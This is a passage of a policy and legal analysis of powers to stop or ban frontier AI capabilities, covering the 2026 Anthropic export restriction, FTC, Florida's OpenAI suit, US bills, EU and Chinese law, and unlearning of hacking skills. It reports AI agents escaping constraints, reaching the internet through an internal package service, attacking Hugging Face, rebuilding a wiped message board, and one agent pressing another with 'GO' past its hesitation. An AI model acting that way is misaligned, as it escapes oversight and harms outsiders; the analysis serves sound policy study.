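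Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said it didn't need their review.

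### What Anthropic changed before the models returned

The letter applied "until further notice" and told Anthropic how to apply for a license, but the published accounts of it mention no repair that would end the restriction. Cruise, by contrast, had a list of steps to complete. Officials also seemed to have different conditions in mind for ending the restriction. Sacks described a request to fix the bypass, whereas an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on June 12 said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could work on the bypass but not on the government's defenses.

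Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and access returned in stages.

| Dates | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Public | Selected partners |
| June 12 to 26 | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| June 26 to 30 | Off for all customers | Opened to approved US organizations |
| From July 1 | Public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

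On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organizations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The less protected model therefore came back first. That makes sense if the government was worried about who might use the models, since it could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public.

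Anthropic's main technical change was a new classifier, which it trained with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests from honest users during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, it is less clear why the models had to go offline.

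Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 in return for three commitments from Anthropic. The company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the letter as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "circumstances change."

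Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, provide computing power for government testing, and watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks. It is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. An agreed scale might have shortened the June dispute, which was largely about the first two criteria.

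### The legal basis

The order was an export control. US law requires a license to send certain goods and technology abroad, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is-informed" letter, without first publishing a rule or taking comments. The department has used these letters fairly regularly for computer chips bound for China, according to Just Security.

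Lutnick cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why applying them here was new. The regulation applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet isn't an export if they don't receive the underlying technology. Fable 5 users send requests and get answers back, while the model stays on a server.

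The government might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on enough of those answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules generally don't treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he thinks a ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was in dispute.

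Rozenshtein also points out that a control limited to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would have fit the law best but achieved little. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so such a control would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

No court settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order thrown out. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by the company's law firm, Spencer Fane.

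Executive Order 14,409, which Trump signed on June 2, didn't supply the missing authority (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." The order also told agencies to design a voluntary program in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

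The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but this clause doesn't prohibit them. Another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched, so the Commerce Department could still use export law if that law covers access to a model. None of the bills that would create an explicit power to block models had become law by early December.

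### OpenAI's delayed release

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving an order. It had shown the government the model's capabilities before the launch, and on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI wrote that this shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept good tools from users and cyber defenders. teiss reported that Altman accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

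OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), but the report doesn't describe them. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published July 8, a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

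That was formally correct. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. But OpenAI received the request two weeks after the government restricted two models from Anthropic, its main competitor, for refusing a similar one. Kessler later gave companies good reason to treat such requests as orders when he told the House committee that they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary path.

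### Arguments for the power and against its use

An export lawyer made the best case for the government in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. The lawyer argued that if officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, they should stop access first and debate the technical details later, because a few days offline can be reversed but an attack on a hospital or a power grid may not be. This justifies a fast first step much better than a further two weeks without a published reason.

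Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called in an essay for a power that would be based on outside assessments and include protection against political favoritism. The company complained that the June order came without a transparent, fair process grounded in technical facts.

Many critics objected to the process. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. At the House hearing, the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Legion's lawyers note in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that even the letter ending the controls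 set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no hearing or appeal.

The R Street Institute makes a more basic objection: export controls depend on physical goods that inspectors can track. This is largely right about software that people can copy, and an open-weight model could not have been recalled after three days. The objection is less convincing for Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled.

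Some people suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year after it refused to allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But it lifted the controls after 18 days and asked OpenAI to delay a model too, which suggests that its concern about hacking was at least partly genuine.

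### How much of a precedent is it?

The episode showed that a company can withdraw a deployed frontier model worldwide in under five hours. Outsiders could also see the withdrawal, because every customer lost access at once. Checking compliance with the order as Lutnick wrote it would have been much harder, because someone would have had to establish each user's nationality.

The episode provides much less evidence about deterrence. A penalty deters misconduct when companies know beforehand what will trigger it, and no rule specified how resistant to jailbreaks Fable 5 had to be. According to Anthropic, every model has some narrow jailbreak, so any developer could have been in the same position. The restriction also had no fixed length, so other companies couldn't work out how much they stood to lose.

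Other developers could learn from the June restrictions to agree when the administration asks them to hold a model back. That may make releases safer if the officials have good technical evidence, but it gives companies little reason to build better safeguards before officials contact them.

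## Who has the legal power to bar a frontier developer from deploying a capability?

No US official clearly has the power to penalize a frontier developer by banning it from offering a capability for a set period. The FTC could negotiate such a ban, and Florida has asked a state court for limits on OpenAI that come fairly close to one. Four bills proposed in Congress would let officials stop dangerous models. The European Commission has had explicit power over general-purpose models since August 2026, and Chinese officials have suspended an AI service for a fixed number of days.

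### What the FTC could win

In a settlement, the FTC can get almost any restriction the developer will accept. A developer that had misled parents about its safeguards might agree not to offer companion chatbots to teenagers for three years.

A developer with a profitable product would probably refuse, and the FTC would then have to prove that the developer broke the law. Deception, such as advertising a safeguard that the developer knew didn't work, would usually be easier to prove than unfairness. A developer accused of unfairness could point to the useful things customers do with the capability. The FTC would do better to challenge a narrower practice, such as releasing the capability without testing it, as it did with Rite Aid.

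Past misconduct alone may not be enough for a federal court to impose a ban. The FTC Act lets the agency seek an injunction in federal court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania threw out a case about conduct that had ended five years earlier. That probably explains why the FTC, which sued Rite Aid in the same state, alleged that the company might start using facial recognition again. A developer that withdrew a capability as soon as problems appeared could use the Shire defense too. The FTC could avoid that defense by bringing the case before its own administrative judge, where the statute lets it act on past violations.

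The ban would also have to fit the offense. Courts allow the FTC to restrict more than the original violation if the restriction is reasonably related to it. They consider how serious and deliberate the violation was, whether the company has committed others, and how easily it could repeat the practice with another product. A two-year ban on automated hacking tools would be much easier to defend after a lie about hacking safeguards than after a billing scam. The order would also have to be specific enough to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court struck down an order that told a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because the order was too vague to enforce. An order not to sell a particular function until June 2029 would be much clearer.

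The FTC's recent decisions make a contested ban unlikely when customers are mainly the ones misusing the model, since the agency rejected that basis for liability when it released Rytr from its order. A case about a developer's own false claims is more plausible. The agency based General Motors' five-year ban on the company's misrepresentations, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children.

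Under federal procurement rules, an agency can also debar a dishonest developer from government business, generally for no more than three years. US law therefore already provides for a fixed-term ban, although it covers only one customer. Agencies may use it only to protect the government, not to punish the developer.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state circuit court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Five of the ten counts rest on Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state also wants the court to declare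 OpenAI's marketing and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, published by the privacy group EPIC.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply before any trial. It would stop OpenAI from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). He cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, hacked other companies' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). He argues that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). He also challenged Altman,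 who had endorsed slowing AI development that month, to "join our ask to the court" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*).

A temporary injunction normally lasts until the judge decides the case or changes the order, so neither restriction would be a fixed-term ban. The demand for guardrails resembles a suspension until repair, because OpenAI could resume development once it had them. The restriction on minors would bar a class of customer, as the Clearview order does.

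To get the injunction, Florida generally has to show that it is likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, that money couldn't make up for the harm, and that the order would serve the public interest. The request about minors fits the lawsuit fairly well, since children in Florida use ChatGPT and the state accuses OpenAI of misleading their families. The request about development is much more ambitious, because consumer protection law covers how a company treats its customers, and a company training a model in California hasn't yet sold it to anyone in Florida. Uthmeier's best answer is that OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders during a test, before any customer had used them, so a court that waited for the product's release might act too late. He would still have to connect that danger to Florida's consumers and to the ten counts.

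No ruling on the motion appears to be public as of early December 2026. Even a narrow win would matter well beyond Florida, because every state has a consumer protection law that its attorney general can enforce. State laws written for AI are less useful for this purpose. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation but doesn't create a power to stop a model.

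### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much a developer would have to do before release.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes an earlier version that required independent assessments and applied to developers that spent heavily on AI research. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could find it hard to predict which models the government would block.

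Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could keep a model off the market without first proving that it was dangerous, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Under both Schiff's and Trahan's bills, independent organizations would do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors, two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and government evaluators inside AI companies would test them before the companies used them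 internally. Such testing could have made a difference before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hashim and colleagues point out that the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

The fourth proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario," which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). That definition fits an agent's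 escape, but it fits poorly if a developer knowingly sells a reckless product, because the model is then doing what the developer intended.

Published accounts of the bills give no fixed length for a stop, so the last column of the table is partly inferred from how each bill works.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what finding | Likely end of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government, probably through the new regulator | The model is dangerous | The regulator is satisfied |
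| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | None needed before release | Approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | The model meets federal standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Loss of control | The developer regains control |

None of the four bills seems to include a fixed-term ban as a penalty. They are meant to keep dangerous models out of use, so a developer could presumably release a safe model the day after a serious violation. The MONITOR Act would be the easiest to adapt. Congress could let the regulator refuse a developer's applications for a particular capability for, say, two years after the developer lied in an earlier application.

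The sponsors and reporters also don't describe any special right of appeal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can normally challenge an agency's final decision in federal court, and a judge can put the decision on hold during the case. Congress exempted most export control decisions from that act, including the kind of order the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. So even a bill that didn't mention appeals would probably give developers more protection than they had that month.

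The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control. The politics have changed quickly. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three proposals for a Commerce Department regulator would override stronger state laws.

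### The European Union

The European Commission has the clearest power over frontier models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require the developer to meet its duties under the Act, such as documenting the model, or to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation. These demands are formally "requests," but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

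Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission doesn't appear to have publicly restricted or withdrawn any model so far, which is not surprising after four months.

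National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool. If a system is risky and breaks the rules, the authority can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market. Other countries and the Commission can then object. When one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise the product. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to delay them, until December 2027 for many uses.

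The Act also bans some practices outright, and these bans have applied since February 2025. One covers building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, which closely describes Clearview's method. Enforcement has started slowly. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has finished its first inspections for banned practices, which included the telemarketing industry (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

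The AI Act doesn't provide for a fixed-term ban as a penalty. It uses fines to punish the company and restrictions to address the risk, so a developer that fixed its model in a month could ask the Commission to lift them.

European privacy law comes closer to allowing such a ban. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" of personal data. The Italian regulator used this power against ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek had told the regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. An authority could, in principle, write an end date into such an order.

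The GDPR has two limits as a source of bans on AI capabilities. It protects personal data, so it is little help against a model that is good at hacking but handles personal data lawfully. And if a developer has its European base in Ireland, as OpenAI does, the Irish regulator normally takes the lead. Another country's regulator can act alone in an emergency, but for no more than three months. It can do so without finding the developer at fault.

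### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let officials order a provider to correct a violation. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious.

In 2024 the internet regulator in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, suspended a writing website's updates and AI writing function for 15 days because its AI had generated prohibited content. The regulator also warned the operator of the site, called Kaishanhou, and ordered it to improve its content controls.

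Here a regulator imposed a time-limited ban on deploying a generative AI function as a penalty for past misconduct. The case differs from the American examples in the ban's length and its target, a small website that was presumably in no position to resist. The offense is also a reason for caution, because Chinese law forbids a good deal of political speech, and a regulator that can stop a dangerous product can use the same power to punish a company for letting users criticize the government.

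### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Legal powers to bar a developer from deploying a capability are rare, as are stopping requirements of any kind. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey have binding ones, and these often lack detail. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires a high-risk system to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" but rarely specifies who should use it or when.

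Perez also examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different companies separately classified each incident, following instructions he had fixed in advance. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for the analysis, nobody stopped the system.

Perez then asked what was missing in the incidents where a stop had been possible. For informational, economic or societal harms, it was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it, while for harms that were physical or involved an AI agent, it was mostly the technical ability to stop the system. A legal power to ban a capability would therefore help most with the first group. An agent that has copied itself to other computers may keep running even if a judge orders it stopped.

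Fixing the instructions in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories to get a striking result. Using two models helps catch random mistakes, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistake.

The incident reports are a larger problem, because journalists write about harm when it happens and may never mention that the company switched the system off a week later. If they left out half of all stops, the true share of incidents with a stop would be about 40 percent instead of 20, and 60 percent would still have had none. The finding that most incidents end without a stop is therefore fairly robust, though the exact figure is not.

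The 80 percent also doesn't measure how often a ban would have helped. Some harms, such as the spread of a fake video, are over before anyone can react. Reported incidents aren't a random sample of AI harms either, and an embarrassing chatbot answer counts as much in the total as a fatal crash.

Perez recommends that developers and others keep the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could intervene. He would also let officials order the companies that run the underlying infrastructure to make emergency stops. Such orders could help enforce a ban on a frontier developer, because a cloud company could cut off a model even if its developer refused to cooperate. They would be less effective against a developer that owns its data centers.

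### Would a ban violate free speech?

A developer could argue that a ban on a chatbot is a ban on speech. US courts haven't settled whether a model's answers count as speech. In 2025, a federal judge declined to hold that they do at an early stage of the lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. But users also have a right to receive information, and courts are especially suspicious of orders that block speech before publication.

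Two Supreme Court decisions would help the developer. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down an order that shut a newspaper because it had printed defamatory articles. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), it rejected a Texas law that let judges stop a theater from showing future films because it had shown obscene ones. An order barring a chatbot from discussing drugs for five years because some of its past answers were harmful would have much the same defect.

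The government's best precedent against a First Amendment challenge is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent the closure, since the state was responding to the prostitution and not to the books. By the same reasoning, a court could bar a developer from offering an agent that breaks into computers, because breaking into a computer is an act even when the agent does it by writing text.

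Many capabilities fall between speech and conduct. A model's explanation of a software flaw communicates ideas to a security researcher, but it can also help a criminal. A judge might apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Illinois court did to Clearview's faceprints, and ask whether the ban restricts more speech than it needs to. This test favors narrow bans, so an order against automated attacks on other people's systems is much more likely to survive than one against all discussion of hacking.

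Courts may also defer to Congress on national security. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the Chinese owner of TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied on the government's concern about data collection. But Congress had passed that law specifically about TikTok, and an agency acting under a vague older statute would have a weaker case.

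### Would a ban be fair to the developer?

The Constitution requires the government to give a company notice and a fair hearing before taking away something valuable, except in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to stop dangerous mining immediately and hold the hearing afterward. The same exception would probably allow an official to halt an AI agent that was attacking hospitals.

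A regulator that imposes a ban before holding a hearing must hold one soon afterward. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could act before a hearing but ruled against it because the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his side. Short bans are therefore legally risky for the government, since they can end before a hearing takes place. A regulator that wanted to ban a capability for a month would need to hold the hearing within days or delay the ban until after it.

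Developers can also object that nobody told them the rule, as Anthropic could in June 2026. Supporters of bans can reply that the rule should therefore be written down. A developer would struggle to claim surprise if a law listed the violations that lead to a ban, such as hiding test results from the regulator, and the maximum ban for each.

Treating the ban as a penalty could also give the developer a right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that anyone accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks fines, because fines are meant to punish and deter. It isn't clear whether this reasoning extends to bans, which take no money. If Congress let an agency ban capabilities as punishment, a developer would argue that it does, and the agency might have to prove its case to a jury. Congress couldn't avoid a trial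 by passing a statute that bans a named developer from deploying a capability as punishment, because the Constitution forbids legislators to punish a particular party without one.

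## Can one capability of a general-purpose model be banned for a fixed term?

A regulator could ban some capabilities for a fixed term. It would do better to ban something the developer gives an AI agent, such as a live internet connection, than a skill such as hacking. Engineers can turn off the connection, but they can't cleanly remove the hacking skill, because it comes largely from the same training that makes the model good at programming.

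### Why hacking is harder to define than facial recognition in shops

The Rite Aid order specified a technology, a purpose and a kind of place. A system either compares customers' faces with a database or doesn't, and Rite Aid could switch off one that does without affecting its cash registers.

A general-purpose model has no separate hacking component to switch off. To break into a program, the model has to read the code, find a mistake and write an exploit for it. Fixing the mistake also requires reading the code and finding it, and programmers often need a working exploit to prove that it matters. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the Chinese AI company Moonshot traced its model's hacking skill, which it hadn't set out to train, to security material in the model's general training data and in its reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for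 success.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese officials have drafted rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Malware generation is a fairly clear target for a ban, but security teams also look for vulnerabilities every day, which is presumably why the draft only restricts those tools.

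"Acting unsupervised" is a matter of degree. A person might approve each of an agent's actions, approve one in a hundred, or read a summary the next morning. An order would also have to define who counts as a supervisor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A rule that required "authorization" without specifying that it come from a human might have allowed this.

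### Four things a ban could target

An order could name a model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This makes its scope clear, but a slightly retrained and renamed copy may fall outside it. Other models may have the same ability. An unreleased research model led the attack on Hugging Face, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of its exploits. OpenAI later quarantined the research model, but the quarantine did not cover Sol.

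A ban on a use, such as attacking other people's computers, would still allow defensive work. But a hospital's security team and a thief may send the same request. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer can control a model without controlling what people do with its answers. An answer that looks harmless may give a criminal the one piece of information they lacked. A ban on a use therefore works best when the developer is the user or can check who its customers are.

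A regulator could instead set a maximum score on a hacking test, but a model's score would depend heavily on the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on the company's in-house test. US and British government institutes tried it on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, and it failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to CAISI. Scores also depend on how much computation a model may use, so a developer might stay under the limit by testing its model with less. OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

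The remaining option is to ban a permission, such as network access or the authority to spend money. Engineers can check permissions much more easily than skills, but an agent may obtain a permission that nobody gave it. OpenAI had left internet access off in many of the research model's training environments, but the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software packages. Artifactory had its own internet connection, and the agents sent requests through it. Perez warns that stopping an agentic system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Something similar happened when OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July. The rebuild wiped the message board the agents had made there, but they had a new one by July 8.

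A permission is still the best of these targets for a ban, because engineers can find and close a leaking connection, but nobody knows exactly which parts of a model's training to remove so that it can no longer hack.

### Blocking requests or withdrawing the model

A developer can comply with a ban on hacking by putting classifiers around the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Classifiers are quick to install and easy to remove when the ban ends. But the model keeps the skill, some harmful requests get through, and stricter classifiers block more honest users. If a classifier has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, independent of the others, someone who makes 300 attempts still has about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through.

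Some developers' safeguards do less than this. CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from developing exploits or attempting offensive operations.

Withdrawing the whole model is more reliable, but customers also lose every harmless use, as Anthropic's did in June. The developer's employees could still run the company's own copies unless the order covered internal use.

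### What Moonshot removed and what remained

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, after trying to remove the material that had taught its model to hack. It cut security-related data from later training and from reinforcement learning but kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a similar version without the cuts to measure their effect.

Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. It had three attempts at each task.

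| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but canceled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3. An attacker often needs to exploit only one flaw. With two to try, and assuming the results are independent, the released model would succeed on at least one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the uncut version.

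Stricter removal might achieve more than this. Moonshot wanted only to avoid advancing "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release, not to disable hacking. By that standard it did reasonably well, since DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). K3.1 Pro also builds on the same base as K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. A developer could retrain from scratch with much stricter cuts, but that would cost far more and might make the model worse at programming.

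### Why suppressing an answer doesn't remove a skill

Developers often propose unlearning as a cheaper way to take a capability out of a finished model. Bogen and colleagues argue that people use the word for two things, removal and suppression. Removal aims to eliminate the effect of particular training data on the model. Suppression uses further training or a filter to make the model less likely to give certain answers, but what the model learned may still be there.

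Removal is hard because a model doesn't store facts in separate places the way a database does. Even retraining from scratch without the unwanted data may not work, because models combine what they learn from different sources. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because he appears in some people's personal photos. A model could also use high school chemistry to work out how to make a toxic molecule, and removing all high school chemistry would be absurd. Moonshot's result is newer evidence that the same problem affects hacking, since its model could still exploit most of the flaws after the company removed the security material.

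Suppression is cheaper but easier to undo. A user can paste the missing information into a prompt, and the model may then reason with it as if it had never been removed. Researchers have also restored a model's dangerous biology answers after unlearning by training it further on unrelated, harmless material. The developer also can't get rid of all the forbidden knowledge, because someone has to teach the filter to recognize what it should block.

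Bogen and colleagues therefore tell policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X." Since no method gives perfect results, they recommend judging whether a developer took reasonable steps. That is a sensible standard for a ban, because a developer that had to guarantee its model could never help a hacker would have to withdraw the model. For a temporary ban, suppression also has an advantage over removal, since the developer can restore the capability without retraining when the ban ends.

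### Why nobody can recall open weights

Classifiers and withdrawal work only while the developer controls the computers running the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by November 4. K3's files take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and fit on a single hard drive. People can copy them, strip out the safeguards and run the model offline.

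A ban on Moonshot could stop its own online service and its next release, but not the use of copies that other people had already downloaded. The cuts to K3.1 Pro's training data would affect every copy, unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers, but a user with enough security data could offset them by training the model further. A regulator that wants to restrict an open-weight model therefore has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

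Banning a permission doesn't solve this either, because whoever runs a copy decides what it can connect to.

### How long should the ban last?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall about 169-fold in two years. The table applies this rate to a hacking task that costs $10,000 in computing when the ban begins.

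| Time since the ban began | Cost of the same task |
|---|---|
| Six months | $2,800 |
| One year | $770 |
| Two years | $59 |
| Five years | 3 cents |

A five-year ban tied to a fixed level of skill would therefore come to cover cheap, common tools. The banned developer couldn't sell something that every competitor offered, and the public would get almost no protection. Epoch AI's rate is an average over benchmarks, so the price of hacking may fall more slowly or more quickly. Moonshot's models improved very fast, though. K3 appeared in July 2026 (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026), and its successor went from 33 to 81 percent in about three months despite the cuts.

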